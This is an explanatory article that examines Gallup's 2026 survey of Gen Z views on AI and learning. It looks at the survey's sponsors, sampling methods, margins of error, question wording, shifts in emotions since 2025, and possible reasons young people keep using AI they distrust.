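# Gen Z's worry that AI harms learning and thinking: the 2026 Gallup survey

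## Whom did Gallup ask, and how?

In a survey published in April 2026, eight in ten Americans aged 14 to 29 said that AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster will likely make learning harder. More of them expected AI to hurt than to help their creativity and critical thinking, described in the survey as the ability to "think carefully about information".

The findings come from Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a report on how Gen Z (people born between 1997 and 2012) sees generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Gallup defined generative AI as technology that creates new content "based on what you tell it to do", and gave writing, brainstorming and making images as examples. The questions printed in the report use the broader phrase "artificial intelligence", so some respondents may have had other kinds of software in mind.

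### The sponsors and their interests

Gallup, an American polling company, carried out the survey with the Walton Family Foundation, a charity, and GSV Ventures, an investment firm. The partners released the results on 9 April 2026, according to the Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026). Gallup does research for clients, so the two partners presumably paid for the survey, though the report credits all three organisations and doesn't mention funding. The survey is part of a series called Voices of Gen Z, which the foundation and Gallup began in May 2023, according to Gallup's *Parenting Gen Z* (2024).

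Both partners have a stake in how schools use technology. Descendants of Helen Walton and Walmart's founder, Sam Walton, lead the Walton Family Foundation, which has education as one of its three fields of work. The foundation has more than $220 million in active grants for reading and mathematics from kindergarten to eighth grade, according to its *Building the Foundational Skills for Future Student Success*. It also funds AI in schools directly. Digital Promise (2026), an education non-profit, lists it among the funders of a programme that builds shared AI resources for teaching.

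GSV Ventures has a commercial interest in the use of AI in education. The firm's *GSV Impact* says it invests in learning "From Pre-K to Gray", that is, from nursery school to old age, and has 82 companies in its portfolio. One of its investment themes, "Robo-Ed", is the use of AI to widen access to education and speed up learning and teaching. Built In's company profile, *GSV Ventures*, lists Coursera, Class Dojo and Course Hero among its holdings. The GSV name also appears on the ASU+GSV Summit, a yearly trade gathering in San Diego that draws more than 7,000 investors, entrepreneurs, educators and policymakers.

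These interests run against the main finding, since an investor in AI for education seems to gain little from a headline that young people expect AI to damage their learning. A sceptic could reply that alarm also helps investors by creating demand for better products and for guidance. That suspicion fits the advice published with the survey results better than the results themselves. Gallup's report ends by urging schools and employers to offer "structured, purposeful AI engagement". Walton Family Foundation's *Guiding Gen Z Through The Age of AI* (2026) calls knowing how to use AI "no longer optional" and recommends AI literacy and clear rules. In the foundation's *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025), a co-president of GSV had already asked for "real training, clear policies". This advice may be sensible, but it doesn't follow from respondents' worry, and readers who want less AI in schools could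 cite the same survey.

### A panel chosen by chance

Gallup surveyed 1,572 people on the web from 24 February to 4 March 2026. They lived in all 50 states and the District of Columbia and came from the Gallup Panel, a standing pool of about 100,000 adults who have agreed to take surveys. The panel is probability-based, meaning that Gallup invites people by choosing home addresses or dialling telephone numbers at random, and people cannot sign themselves up.

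Many cheaper online polls use opt-in panels, which people can volunteer to join. Gallup explains in an article on opt-in sampling that nobody knows how likely any given person was to enter such a panel, and the usual calculation of a margin of error depends on knowing that. Opt-in surveys of young people are a known problem. After an opt-in survey in December 2023 produced striking results on Holocaust denial among young Americans, Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation, put five of the same questions to its own randomly recruited panel. It concluded that the opt-in results may have misled the public. Cleaning up an opt-in sample afterwards is also difficult. Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods. One of them, matching respondents to voter records, increased error because it removed genuine people.

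Gallup invites people to its panel at random, but most decline. Gallup (2022) put the panel's typical recruitment rate at about 10%, and the typical response rate for a week-long survey of panel members at about 40%. So about 4% of the people first selected answer a given survey, before accounting for members who have dropped out. Members under 30 drop out at an above-average rate. Gallup published no response rate for the 2026 survey.

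A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer hold different views from those who do not. Pollsters guard against this by weighting, which means counting some respondents for more and others for less until the sample resembles the population. *The AI Paradox* mentions weighting without listing the characteristics used, but Walton Family Foundation's *New Gallup Survey Shows How Human Connection in School Drives Gen Z* (2026) lists them for a later survey in the same series: gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. The list does not include attitudes to technology, so if young people who dislike AI also tend to ignore web surveys, weighting by age and region will not correct for their absence, and the survey will understate the dislike. The survey could also overstate it, since people with a grievance may be keener to answer.

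### Teenagers reached through their parents

Gallup stopped recruiting children to the panel in about 2012, so it reached the youngest respondents through adult panel members who had said that a child aged 18 or younger lived in their household. It surveyed 695 people aged 14 to 18 this way. The other 877 respondents, aged 18 to 29, were panel members themselves.

A teenager enters the survey only if a parent belongs to the panel, opens the invitation and passes it on, and the teenager then agrees. Many people can drop out during these steps. A comparable Pew Research Center survey, which also reached teenagers through their parents, had a cumulative response rate of 5%. Parents who join panels and forward surveys may be more organised than average, or more interested in the subject. Gallup found that school-age respondents use AI much more when their parents use it often, so if panel parents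 are unusually heavy or light users of AI, their children probably are too.

The route may also affect what a teenager is willing to write. Some will have answered on a family computer or with a parent nearby, and a 15-year-old might then play down using AI for homework or repeat the family's views on it. Of the respondents still at school, 59% had talked to their parents about AI, and 79% of those, or nearly half of the whole group, had discussed the risk of relying on it too much.

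Gallup doesn't estimate either effect. The previous year's survey, which reached respondents the same way, suggests that parents aren't simply passing their own worry on to their children. In that survey, 21% of school-age respondents said AI made them anxious, compared with 53% of adults, according to the Walton Family Foundation. If the teenagers were copying worried parents, the share who were anxious themselves would be below 21%.

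### School students and adults

Most of the report's comparisons by age are between the 656 K-12 students, who were still at school, and the 916 Gen Z adults, who had left K-12 school. K-12 is the American term for kindergarten through twelfth grade, the last year of high school. These two groups do not quite match the two recruitment routes, since at least 39 of the 695 teenagers reached through parents had already finished school.

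The Gen Z adults in the survey include college students, people who work, people who do neither, and 29-year-olds who graduated years ago. Gallup reports some results for employed adults but none for college students alone, so a university can't use the report to learn what its own undergraduates think. The figures under headings that refer to "Gen Z students" come from K-12 students.

### How precise the figures are

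The margin of error indicates how far a survey's result is likely to be from the true figure for all of Gen Z because of who happened to be chosen. For the full 2026 sample of 1,572 people, it is ±3.6 percentage points at 95% confidence, meaning that if Gallup repeated the survey many times in the same way, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. Smaller groups give rougher estimates, so the margin is ±5.4 points for K-12 students alone and ±4.6 for Gen Z adults.

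Pollsters normally quote the margin of error for a share near 50%, where it is widest. For a share of 80% in the full sample, it falls to about ±2.9 points.

Weighting makes all these margins larger. When some respondents count for more than others, the sample gives less precise estimates than its size suggests. Statisticians call this a design effect. The polling firm Langer Research Associates warns that it increases sampling error, and Gallup's margins allow for it. The effect is considerable here, since an unweighted simple random sample of only about 740 people would have the same margin of ±3.6 points.

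Comparing two groups takes one more step, since both figures could be off, and in opposite directions. U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing American Community Survey (ACS) Estimates Using Margins of Error* sets out the method. Square the two margins, add them, and take the square root; the result is the margin on the difference. For K-12 students and Gen Z adults in 2026:

√(5.4² + 4.6²) = √50.32 ≈ 7.1 points

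A gap wider than 7.1 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but a narrower one could easily be. In the 2026 survey, 56% of K-12 students and 48% of Gen Z adults said they used AI at least weekly, a gap of 8 points, which is just above that threshold. Gallup also reports higher weekly use among males (54%) than females (50%). If the sample divides about evenly by sex, the margin on that difference is also around 7 points, so the 4-point gap is not evidence of a real difference.

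The rule works for separate groups of people, but not for two answers to the same question, such as the share who expect AI to help and the share who expect it to hurt. Each respondent can choose only one answer, so a sample that happens to overstate one share tends to understate the other, and the gap between them varies more. The margin of error on that gap can reach twice the published figure, or about 7 points for the full 2026 sample.

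These calculations account only for chance differences in who was sampled. A leading question, a parent in the room or a group of people who never answer surveys can shift a result by more than the margin of error, and a larger sample would not correct that.

### The 2025 survey as a baseline

The same three organisations had surveyed Gen Z about AI a year earlier, and most statements about change over time rely on that survey. Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence* reports answers from 3,465 people aged 13 to 28, surveyed from 6 to 13 March 2025. Gallup found them in the same way, through the panel and through parents on it. The 2025 figures are more precise because that survey had more than twice as many respondents. The last column below applies the Census Bureau's method to the change between the two years.

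| Group | 2025 survey | 2026 survey | Smallest change unlikely to be chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,465 people, ±2.4 | 1,572 people, ±3.6 | about 4.3 points |
| K-12 students | 1,460 people, ±3.3 | 656 people, ±5.4 | about 6.3 points |
| Gen Z adults | 2,005 people, ±3.3 | 916 people, ±4.6 | about 5.7 points |

Some of the published changes, such as the nine-point rise in the share who say AI makes them angry, are well outside this margin of error, but others are within it. Weekly use of AI went from 47% to 51%, which Gallup rightly treats as no change but the Walton Family Foundation describes as a four-point increase. Gallup is less careful when it says K-12 students "have become more convinced" that they will need AI skills for further education. That share rose from 47% to 52%, which is also within the margin.

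The test may be slightly too strict because it assumes that the two surveys sampled different people. The Walton Family Foundation noted in 2024 that, in an earlier round, Gallup asked parents who had taken part in 2023 to have the same child answer again. When the same people answer twice, some of the sampling error cancels out, so a smaller change can be real. Gallup does not report how many people answered in both 2025 and 2026.

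The age ranges also differ. The 2025 survey included 13-year-olds, so it had more middle school students, who used AI less than high school students did (41% weekly, against 53%). A K-12 figure can therefore rise between the two surveys simply because the students in the second one are older. For example, the share of K-12 students who said their school had rules on AI rose from 51% to 74%. Among high school students alone, the share was already 54% in 2025, so the closer comparison gives a rise of about 20 points instead of 23.

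## How many expect AI to harm their learning and thinking?

In the 2026 survey, 80% of respondents thought it likely that one kind of AI will make learning harder. Only 42% thought AI would hurt their own ability to think carefully about information, and 38% their ability to come up with new ideas. Much of this difference probably comes from how Gallup worded the questions.

### The learning question

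Gallup asked how likely it was that AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster" would "make learning more difficult in the future". Of the respondents, 34% answered "very likely" and 46% "somewhat likely", for the published total of 80%. The other 20% answered "not very likely" or "not at all likely". Allowing for sampling error, the share of Gen Z who think the harm is very likely is probably between 31% and 37%.

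K-12 students were less worried than Gen Z adults. Among the students, 74% gave one of the two "likely" answers, compared with 83% of the adults, according to The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026). The 74, a non-profit education news site, receives money from the Walton Family Foundation. K-12 Dive (2026), another education news site, gives the same figures.

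The gap of 9 points is wider than the 7.1-point margin on differences between these two groups. Because 74% and 83% are well above 50%, the exact margin is smaller still. The groups' own margins shrink to about 4.7 and 3.5 points, and the margin on the difference becomes:

√(4.7² + 3.5²) = √34.34 ≈ 5.9 points

The true gap is therefore probably between 3 and 15 points. Adults are more worried than school students, but the survey isn't precise enough to show whether the difference is small or large.

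One possible reason is that the two groups were thinking of different things. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when a respondent aged 22 in the 2026 survey was 18 or 19. Most people that age or older finished high school without generative AI, so they can compare schooling before and after it, but they were never school pupils with a chatbot. K-12 students have that experience but little to compare it with. Gallup did not ask respondents for their reasons, so this is a guess.

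Gallup also found that younger, male and Black respondents were "much less inclined" than their peers to answer "very likely". The 74 likewise describes men and Black respondents as less concerned, but neither gives figures for the differences by sex or race. As with weekly use, a difference between males and females would have to exceed about 7 points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

Differences have to be larger for smaller groups, whose margins of error are wider. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* gives the example of a poll with a margin of ±3 points for the whole sample and ±8 for a group that makes up 15% of it. In Gallup's 2026 sample, a group of that size would have a margin of about ±9 points and would have to differ from everyone else by about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Gallup did not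 publish the number of Black respondents, so the 15% is only an illustration.

Some of the less worried groups are also heavier users of AI. In the 2026 survey, 57% of Black respondents used it at least weekly, compared with 47% of White respondents, and K-12 students used it more than adults did. Gallup noticed a similar pattern in 2025, when men, K-12 students, and Asian and Black respondents used AI most and were also more likely than average to agree that it has benefits. Gallup left open whether using AI makes people more comfortable with it or comfortable people use it more. Asian respondents don't fit the pattern neatly. About six in ten used AI weekly in 2026, yet Gallup does not list them among the less worried. There may have been too few of them to test for a difference.

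### What the wording covers

The learning question covers only AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster". That description fits a tool that drafts essays or condenses a reading, but not really a tutoring program that gives hints and holds back the answers. ChatGPT is somewhere in between, since it can write a student's homework or quiz the student on it. The question contains no examples, so each respondent had to decide which tools it covered. Someone who expects speed tools to harm learning and tutoring tools to improve it could truthfully answer "very likely".

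Fewer than 20% of respondents would choose AI over a person for services such as tutoring, financial advice and customer service, according to the Walton Family Foundation. But a student can prefer a human tutor and still think an AI tutor is better than none, so this result doesn't show how respondents would have answered a question about AI built for teaching.

The qualifier may also have made people more likely to express worry, since learning presumably comes second in a tool meant mainly for speed. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* shows how strongly an added phrase can affect answers. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Gallup's phrase also draws attention to one side of a trade-off, but it is much milder and probably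 had a smaller effect.

The question also doesn't specify whose learning would be affected. Respondents might have been thinking of their own studies, a sibling's or those of schoolchildren in general, and a confident AI user might expect problems only for other people. "More difficult" could also mean either that people learn less because AI does their practice for them, or that they learn as much but with more effort.

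Respondents could not say that AI would make learning easier, and the four printed answers had no neutral middle, so people who were unsure may have chosen "somewhat likely". Pew Research Center recommends asking people to choose between opposing statements instead of asking whether they agree with a single one. Gallup came closer to that in its questions about thinking and creativity, where people could choose help, harm or neither. Pew also notes that people who fill in a survey themselves tend to pick answers near the top of the list. If Gallup showed the answers in the order it printed them, "very likely" came first, which would have raised the worried share a little. In the questions about abilities, "help a lot" came first, which would have made the results more optimistic.

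When the sponsors and journalists described the result, they changed its meaning:

| Where the wording appears | What causes the difficulty | Whose learning |
|---|---|---|
| The survey question | AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster" | Not stated |
| Gallup's account of the answers | "using AI tools" | "more difficult for them to learn" |
| Walton Family Foundation's press release | "relying on AI to complete tasks faster" | Not stated |
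| K-12 Dive's opening sentence | AI in general | "their learning" |

Gallup's account is the loosest of these because it covers every AI tool and describes harm to the respondents themselves. The Walton Family Foundation changed the cause from how a company designs software to how a person uses it, and the word "relying" suggests dependence. A student who has a chatbot check finished essays could accept the foundation's version and reject Gallup's. The executive summary of the Gallup report says more carefully that most of Gen Z believe efficiency from AI "may come at a cost, particularly to learning".

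The 80% figure is therefore the share of Gen Z who think AI built mainly for speed is likely to make learning harder, not the share who expect AI to harm their own learning. That second share could be higher or lower than 80%, though the answers about personal abilities suggest that it is lower.

Gallup could have measured the effect of the wording by asking a random half of its respondents about "AI tools" and the other half about AI designed for speed. Pew Research Center often tests two versions of a question this way, so that any significant difference in the answers must come from the wording.

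### Faster now, harder later

In the same survey, 46% of respondents agreed that AI tools can help them learn faster, and 56% agreed that the tools can help them work faster. Gallup describes Gen Z as unconvinced that AI improves "even efficiency", which is odd given that 56% is a majority.

In the survey, 46% of respondents said AI can help them learn faster, and 80% said AI designed for speed is likely to make learning harder. These answers seem contradictory, but the shares add up to 126%, so at least 26% of respondents gave both. By the same arithmetic, at least 36% said both that AI speeds up work and that AI designed for speed is likely to make learning harder.

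These people could have held both views consistently. A student who has software condense a chapter finishes it sooner, but may find the next one harder after missing the practice of reading closely. The statements about speed also concern what AI tools *can* do, so a respondent could agree with them and still think most people will use the tools badly. And because the statements cover AI tools in general, a respondent could have been thinking of a tutoring program when agreeing that AI helps with learning, and of an essay generator when predicting that it will make learning harder.

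The answer scales also account for part of the difference. The statements about speed had a neutral option, "neither agree nor disagree", so the 54% who did not agree that AI helps them learn faster include people with no firm view. The learning question would probably have produced a figure below 80% if it had offered a similar option. According to Pew Research Center, agree-or-disagree statements also tend to attract some extra agreement, though less in a web survey than in an interview, so the 46% and 56% may be slightly too high.

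Gallup's 2025 survey shows a similar contrast. 72% agreed that AI can help them find information more easily, but only 43% expected it to help their ability to search for *accurate* information. The accuracy requirement must explain some of the 29-point difference. The rest may be because respondents distinguish between getting help from AI and becoming more capable themselves.

Between the two surveys, the share who agreed that AI can help them learn faster fell from 53% to 46%, and the share who agreed that it can help them work faster fell from 66% to 56%. Both drops are larger than the 4.3 points that chance could easily produce between the two full samples.

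Gallup published no 2025 figure to compare with the 80%, so it is unclear whether more people now expect AI to make learning harder. Stephanie Marken, a senior partner at Gallup, described Gen Z in the Walton Family Foundation's press release as "increasingly concerned about its long-term impact on learning". The share who agree that AI speeds up learning fell from 53% to 46%, which gives her statement some support, but people who stopped agreeing may have become neutral.

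### Three abilities in two surveys

Gallup did ask about three abilities in both years. Respondents rated how much AI would help or hurt each one in their own lives, from "help a lot" to "hurt a lot", with "neither help nor hurt" in the middle. Because it asks about their own lives, this question is a better guide to personal fears than the question about learning. The table combines the 2025 report with Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026). The "neither" column is 100% minus the other answers, so rounding may put it off by about a point.

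| Ability | Expect help, 2025 → 2026 | Expect harm, 2025 → 2026 | Neither, 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for accurate information | 43% → 37% | 38% → 39% | 19% → 24% |
| Coming up with new ideas | 42% → 31% | 36% → 38% | 22% → 31% |
| Thinking carefully about information | 22% → 25% | 49% → 42% | 29% → 33% |

In 2026, fewer than half of respondents expected AI to harm any of the three. Opinion was evenly split between help and harm on information. The share who expected AI to harm careful thinking was 17 points higher than the share who expected it to help, a gap far larger than chance would explain.

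The result for new ideas is closer. Harm led by 7 points, and the margin on a gap between two answers to the same question can reach about 7 points in this sample. The exact margin depends on the shares. If *a* and *b* are the two shares and *n* is the size of a simple random sample with the same precision (about 740 people here), it is:

1.96 × √[(a + b − (a − b)²) / n]

The number 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. With 38% and 31%, the formula gives a margin of about 6.0 points, only slightly less than the 7-point lead. Rounding could have turned a gap of little more than 6 points into 7. Still, more of Gen Z probably expect AI to hurt their creativity than to help it.

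"Creativity" is also Gallup's label for people's ability to come up with new ideas "on their own". This definition leaves out the skill of turning an idea into a good story or design. It also allows for people who get more ideas while using a chatbot but expect to have fewer without it.

Since 2025, Gen Z seems to have lowered its expectations of AI more than it has come to fear it. The share who expected AI to help fell by 6 points for information and 11 for new ideas, both more than the 4.3-point margin of error. The share who expected harm rose by only 1 and 2 points, well within the margin. The neutral share grew by about 5 points for information and 9 for ideas, which accounts for most of the fall in expected help. These are net changes, so individual respondents may have moved in any direction.

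### Did fear for careful thinking ease?

The share who expect AI to harm their careful thinking fell from 49% in 2025 to 42% in 2026. Yet Gallup wrote that concerns about critical thinking "are not significantly different than in 2025". Its margins of error suggest otherwise. The 7-point fall is larger than the 4.3-point margin of error on the change, and the true fall is probably between about 3 and 11 points. Pew Research Center's *Understanding error bars in charts* (2025) offers a simpler check, which is that two estimates differ significantly if the ranges around them do not overlap. The 2025 range (46.6% to 51.4%) and the 2026 range (38.4% to 45.6%) do not overlap. The fall is also larger than the margin at 99% confidence, which is about 5.7 points. Rounding doesn't remove the conflict either, because figures that round to 49% and 42% must be at least 6 points apart.

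The most likely explanation is that Gallup compared the shares of people who expected AI to help. That share rose 3 points, from 22% to 25%, which is within the margin of error. In its web article, Gallup also uses the fall in the share expecting help to measure the changes for ideas and information. If Gallup did the same here, the test was sound, but "concerns" was the wrong word for its result. Gallup may instead have compared average scores across all five answers, or only the shares who chose "hurt a lot". Gallup has not published the test or its result.

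The change in age range cannot explain the fall. The 2026 survey replaced 13-year-olds with 29-year-olds, which affects roughly 6% of the sample if each of the 16 years of age counts about equally. Even if every 13-year-old had expected harm in 2025 and no 29-year-old did in 2026, the overall share would have fallen by only about 6 points. A more plausible difference of 20 points between the two ages would change the share by little more than 1 point. The change in ages may even have raised the share, since adults were more worried than school students about harm to learning and may also be more worried about harm to thinking.

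Question order could have made a larger difference. Pew Research Center reports a December 2008 experiment in which 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the United States when they had just answered a question about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% when that question did not come first. This 10-point difference is larger than the fall in Gallup's survey. Gallup changed its questionnaire between 2025 and 2026, adding curiosity to the list of feelings about AI, and its reports do not give the order of the questions. A change in order could have affected the falls in optimism just as easily.

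Two surveys are also weak evidence of a trend. Pew Research Center advises readers to look for a pattern across several polls, because about one result in 20 differs from the true figure by more than its margin of error.

With those cautions, the comparison suggests that doubt about AI's benefits grew, while fear for critical thinking did not measurably grow and may well have eased. The gap between those who expect AI to harm careful thinking and those who expect it to help shrank from 27 points to 17, with a margin of error of about 7 points on the change. Gallup nevertheless concludes in its web article that Gen Z are "more widely questioning AI's effects on their cognitive skills", including thinking. That fairly summarizes the falling optimism about creativity, but the figures for thinking moved in the opposite direction.

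In 2025, the share of people who expected AI to harm careful thinking was 11 points higher than the share who expected it to harm information searches, and 13 points higher than the share who expected it to harm new ideas. By 2026, those gaps had shrunk to 3 and 4 points. Still, only a quarter of people expect AI to improve careful thinking, compared with 31% for new ideas and 37% for information.

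### Daily users

Even among people who used AI every day, more expected it to hurt their ability to think carefully (43%) than to help it (33%), according to Gallup's 2025 survey. They were much more hopeful about the other abilities. 55% expected AI to help them search for accurate information and 28% expected harm, while 54% expected it to help them come up with new ideas and 32% expected harm.

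Daily users were more optimistic than respondents as a whole about all three abilities. The share who expected AI to help was 12 points higher for information, 12 for new ideas and 11 for careful thinking. But respondents as a whole were so negative about careful thinking that even among daily users, more expected harm than help. The gap was 10 points, with a margin of error of 9 to 10 points because daily users were only 19% of Gen Z. The safest reading is that daily users were at best divided about how AI affects their thinking.

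Gallup suggests that daily users "arguably have the most reliable understanding" of how AI affects their abilities. They know best what they use it for, but a gradual loss of skill is hard to notice in oneself, and nobody can observe how well they would think now if they had never used AI. Daily users are also a self-selected group, since people with strong fears about AI may avoid it. The 43% may therefore understate how common the worry would be if all young people used AI daily. Gallup's 2026 publications contain no matching figures for daily users, so it is unclear whether their expectations about thinking changed along with everyone else's.

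## Why do so many keep using AI they distrust?

Gen Z uses AI about as much as it did in 2025 but likes it much less. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 22% of respondents used AI daily, 29% weekly, 11% monthly and 20% every few months, while 19% never used it. The 51% who used it at least weekly is not a statistically significant change from 47% in 2025. K-12 students were still more likely than Gen Z adults to use it at least weekly (56% against 48%).

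Respondents' feelings about AI changed far more than their habits of using it. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed that AI makes them feel each emotion.

| AI makes me feel | Everyone, 2025 | Everyone, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | People who never use AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | not asked | 49% | 69% | 28% |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | 18% | 59% |
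| Excited | 36% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | 38% | 2% |

Excitement, hope and anger each changed by at least twice the 4.3 points that chance could easily produce between the two surveys. Anxiety did not change.

In *Frustration, Skepticism*, an article for the trade newspaper Education Week, Walsh (2026) interviewed Zach Hrynowski, an education researcher at Gallup and a lead author of its 2026 report. Hrynowski said that "the most prevalent emotions are anger and anxiety". That is true only among the four emotions included in both surveys, since more respondents felt curious than felt either. Curiosity may be a reason to keep trying something one dislikes. Gallup also found mixed feelings in 2025, when 17% of Gen Z reported at least one positive and at least one negative emotion about AI.

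### Users and non-users

Many of the people who dislike AI don't use it. About 31 in every 100 members of Gen Z are angry about AI, and about 11 of those 31 are non-users, who make up 19% of Gen Z and of whom 59% are angry. The other 20 or so still use AI at least a few times a year, and they are roughly a quarter of all users. By the same calculation, about 31 in 100 are anxious about AI and still use it, or 38% of users. Uneasy users are therefore numerous, but they are a minority of the people who use AI.

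Gallup found a "strong relationship between familiarity with AI and more favorable perceptions". This doesn't show that using AI makes people like it, since people who dislike AI have a reason to avoid it. Age and sex could also account for part of the link, because K-12 students and men used AI more than other respondents in 2025 and were also more likely to feel excited than anxious.

Daily users' excitement about AI fell by 18 points over the year, from about 62% to 44%, and their hope fell by 11. This does not fit the idea that using AI makes people approve of it, though the test is rough because the daily users of 2026 are not all the same people as those of 2025. Excitement also fell among people who never use AI, from 10% to 4%. The fall in both groups suggests that something other than personal experience with the tools played a part, such as news about AI or talk among friends.

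Gallup's accounts conflict on whether daily users also became angrier. The report's detailed findings describe their anger and anxiety as "statistically similar to last year's levels". Yet Hrynowski told The 74 that these users were "more angry" than a year earlier, and the report's conclusions refer to rising negative sentiment "even among frequent users". Perhaps the raw figure for anger rose, but by too little to rule out chance. The samples included so few daily users that a rise of up to about 7 points could have gone undetected. Anxiety was nearly unchanged, at 29% of daily users in 2025 and 28% in 2026. The data support a loss of enthusiasm among daily users, but not a rise in anger.

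### Where the bad feeling may come from

Hrynowski's main explanation for the anger is fear for jobs. In The 74, he said one of his "working theories" is that it comes from students nearing graduation who see AI upending the industry they trained for. He suggested something similar in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), noting that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest and that people in mid-career may feel less threatened.

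Some evidence fits this explanation. Among employed Gen Z adults, 48% said the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier, while only 15% said the opposite. In another Gallup study, which The 74 also reported, 42% of bachelor's degree students had reconsidered their major because of AI. But the question about risks did not specify job losses. Workers may also have been thinking of poor-quality work, since 69% said they would most trust work done without AI and only 28% chose AI-assisted work. The age pattern is also ambiguous. The oldest respondents were 29, and most people that age are past their first job. Adults also use AI less than school students do, and lighter users tend to be angrier, so differences in use may partly explain the difference in anger by age.

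College students' own answers give the theory less support. *Gen Z Wants to Quit AI, But Can't* (2026), a survey by the social media company Fizz, found that only 11.4% of the students who wanted AI banned gave job loss as the reason, while 35.4% named environmental damage and data centres. Most respondents (83.9%) believed the jobs they were preparing for would still exist. Likewise, *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) found that 84% of the Dartmouth College students surveyed said AI was changing the nature of jobs in their chosen field, not eliminating them. Students can still worry about finding a first job in a field that survives, so these answers weaken the theory but don't refute it.

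Job fears did seem to be on speakers' minds at graduation ceremonies in spring 2026. CBS News (2026) reported that students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who told them, "There is a fear in your generation." Hrynowski said the booing did not surprise him. But the students could have booed for many reasons, including worry about their learning.

Hrynowski also suspects a link with social media. Many respondents grew up while Vivek Murthy, then US surgeon general, was calling for a warning about its use, and The 74 connects the theory to two jury verdicts against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. But the verdicts came in March 2026 and Gallup finished its survey on 4 March, so they probably came too late to affect the answers. It is still plausible that people who believe one technology harmed them may be quicker to suspect the next. Brookings,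 a Washington think tank, draws a similar connection when it discusses fears that AI will replace human company. It cites a 27-year-old who keeps AI out of her private life because she fears her "social muscles" would waste away. Gallup's published results include no question about social media, so they can't show whether the people most critical of it are also the most wary of AI.

Fortune (2026) offers another cause in a May article, arguing that adults imposed AI on young people, while video games and social media felt like their own. It cites the 74% of K-12 students whose schools have rules on AI, but those rules may forbid AI, so the figure does not show that schools are imposing it. Colleges' contracts with AI companies are better evidence. K-12 Dive reports that more than 200 colleges have joined a $1 billion Google programme of AI tools and training, and that several large universities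 have signed deals with OpenAI. At California State University, more than 3,400 people had signed a faculty petition against renewing a $17 million contract by the time Gallup published its survey.

Parents might be another source of worry, since nearly half of K-12 students had discussed the risk of relying too much on AI with them. Among students who had talked to their parents about AI, though, 62% had discussed practical uses, such as learning or finishing tasks more efficiently, and 57% had discussed its importance for future careers. Gallup has not published a comparison of the worries of students who had these conversations and those who had not. K-12 students are less likely than adults to expect AI to make learning harder, which would be surprising if warnings at home were a main cause.

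### Need and convenience

People can have these worries and still use AI because it saves them time. More than half of Gen Z agreed that AI can help them work faster, and according to the Walton Family Foundation, many turn to it first to find information. At least four in ten also use it for writing, brainstorming and making decisions. Someone looking up a fact or rewording an email benefits immediately, while any harm to learning seems remote.

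Gallup's favoured explanation is that young people expect to need AI. In 2026, 52% of K-12 students agreed that they will need to know how to use AI if they continue their education after high school, and 48% said the same about their future work. Neither share rose by more than the margin of error. Hrynowski told Axios that steady use reflects "reticent acceptance that this technology is here to stay". Gallup has not published a comparison of use between students who expect to need AI and students who don't, so this too is a theory. The theory would also leave much use unexplained, because about half of the students did not agree that they will need AI.

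In the 2025 survey, 59% of Gen Z adults used AI at least monthly, but only 30% used it that often for their jobs. Employers' demands therefore can't directly explain most of the adult use, although some of these adults were students who may have felt pressure from their courses.

Reports conflict on how keen young employees are to use AI. Fortune (2026) wrote in January that Gen Z leads the workplace in adopting AI, despite worries about its effect on critical thinking. But Lin (2026), in *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills*, describes a survey of more than 1,800 white-collar workers by the firm Seramount in which Gen Z was the least likely to use AI at work. Among Gen Z, 58% did so, compared with 60% of baby boomers, 63% of millennials and 67% of Generation X. Only 18% of the Gen Z workers wanted to build AI skills. If that figure holds more widely, most young office workers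 who use AI probably have reasons other than wanting to master it.

Students often say they are short of time. In a 2026 survey at the University of British Columbia in Canada, students answering open questions said they used AI because they needed to be efficient. UBC's *Student Use of AI* links this need to heavy course loads and outside expectations. The students weighed it against concerns about accuracy, academic integrity and the technology's wider harms. A teenager writing in Common Sense Media's *What I Wish Adults Knew About How Teens Use AI* describes "immense pressure to be more, to achieve more, and to do it quickly", and says this leads young people to put accomplishments on paper ahead of their "mental growth". On this account, students may use AI to meet deadlines even when they clearly see that it harms their learning.

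### Pressure from other students

Students who think most of their classmates use AI may feel foolish not using it. In the 2026 survey, 41% of K-12 students thought that all or most of their classmates used AI for schoolwork when they were not supposed to, up from 32% in 2025. The 9-point rise is larger than the 6.3-point margin of error for K-12 students, but the 2025 sample included more middle school students. Among high school students alone, the share was already 35% in 2025, and a rise from 35% to 41% could be chance.

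The question measures what students believe about their classmates, so 41% is neither the share of students who misuse AI nor the share of classrooms where most students do. Hrynowski told Walsh that Gallup asked about classmates because students might not admit to their own wrongdoing. But rumours and a few visible cases can make misuse seem more common than it is. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon found that college students report much more misuse by their peers than by themselves. New school rules may also have raised the figure by banning some uses that were not forbidden before.

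The belief that classmates use AI can put pressure on students to use it even if that belief is wrong. Suppose every student in a class would prefer that nobody used AI for essays, but each thinks the others do and that the teacher will compare the results. Anyone who writes without AI then risks a lower mark and gains little if the others keep using it, so all of them may use AI while wishing it did not exist.

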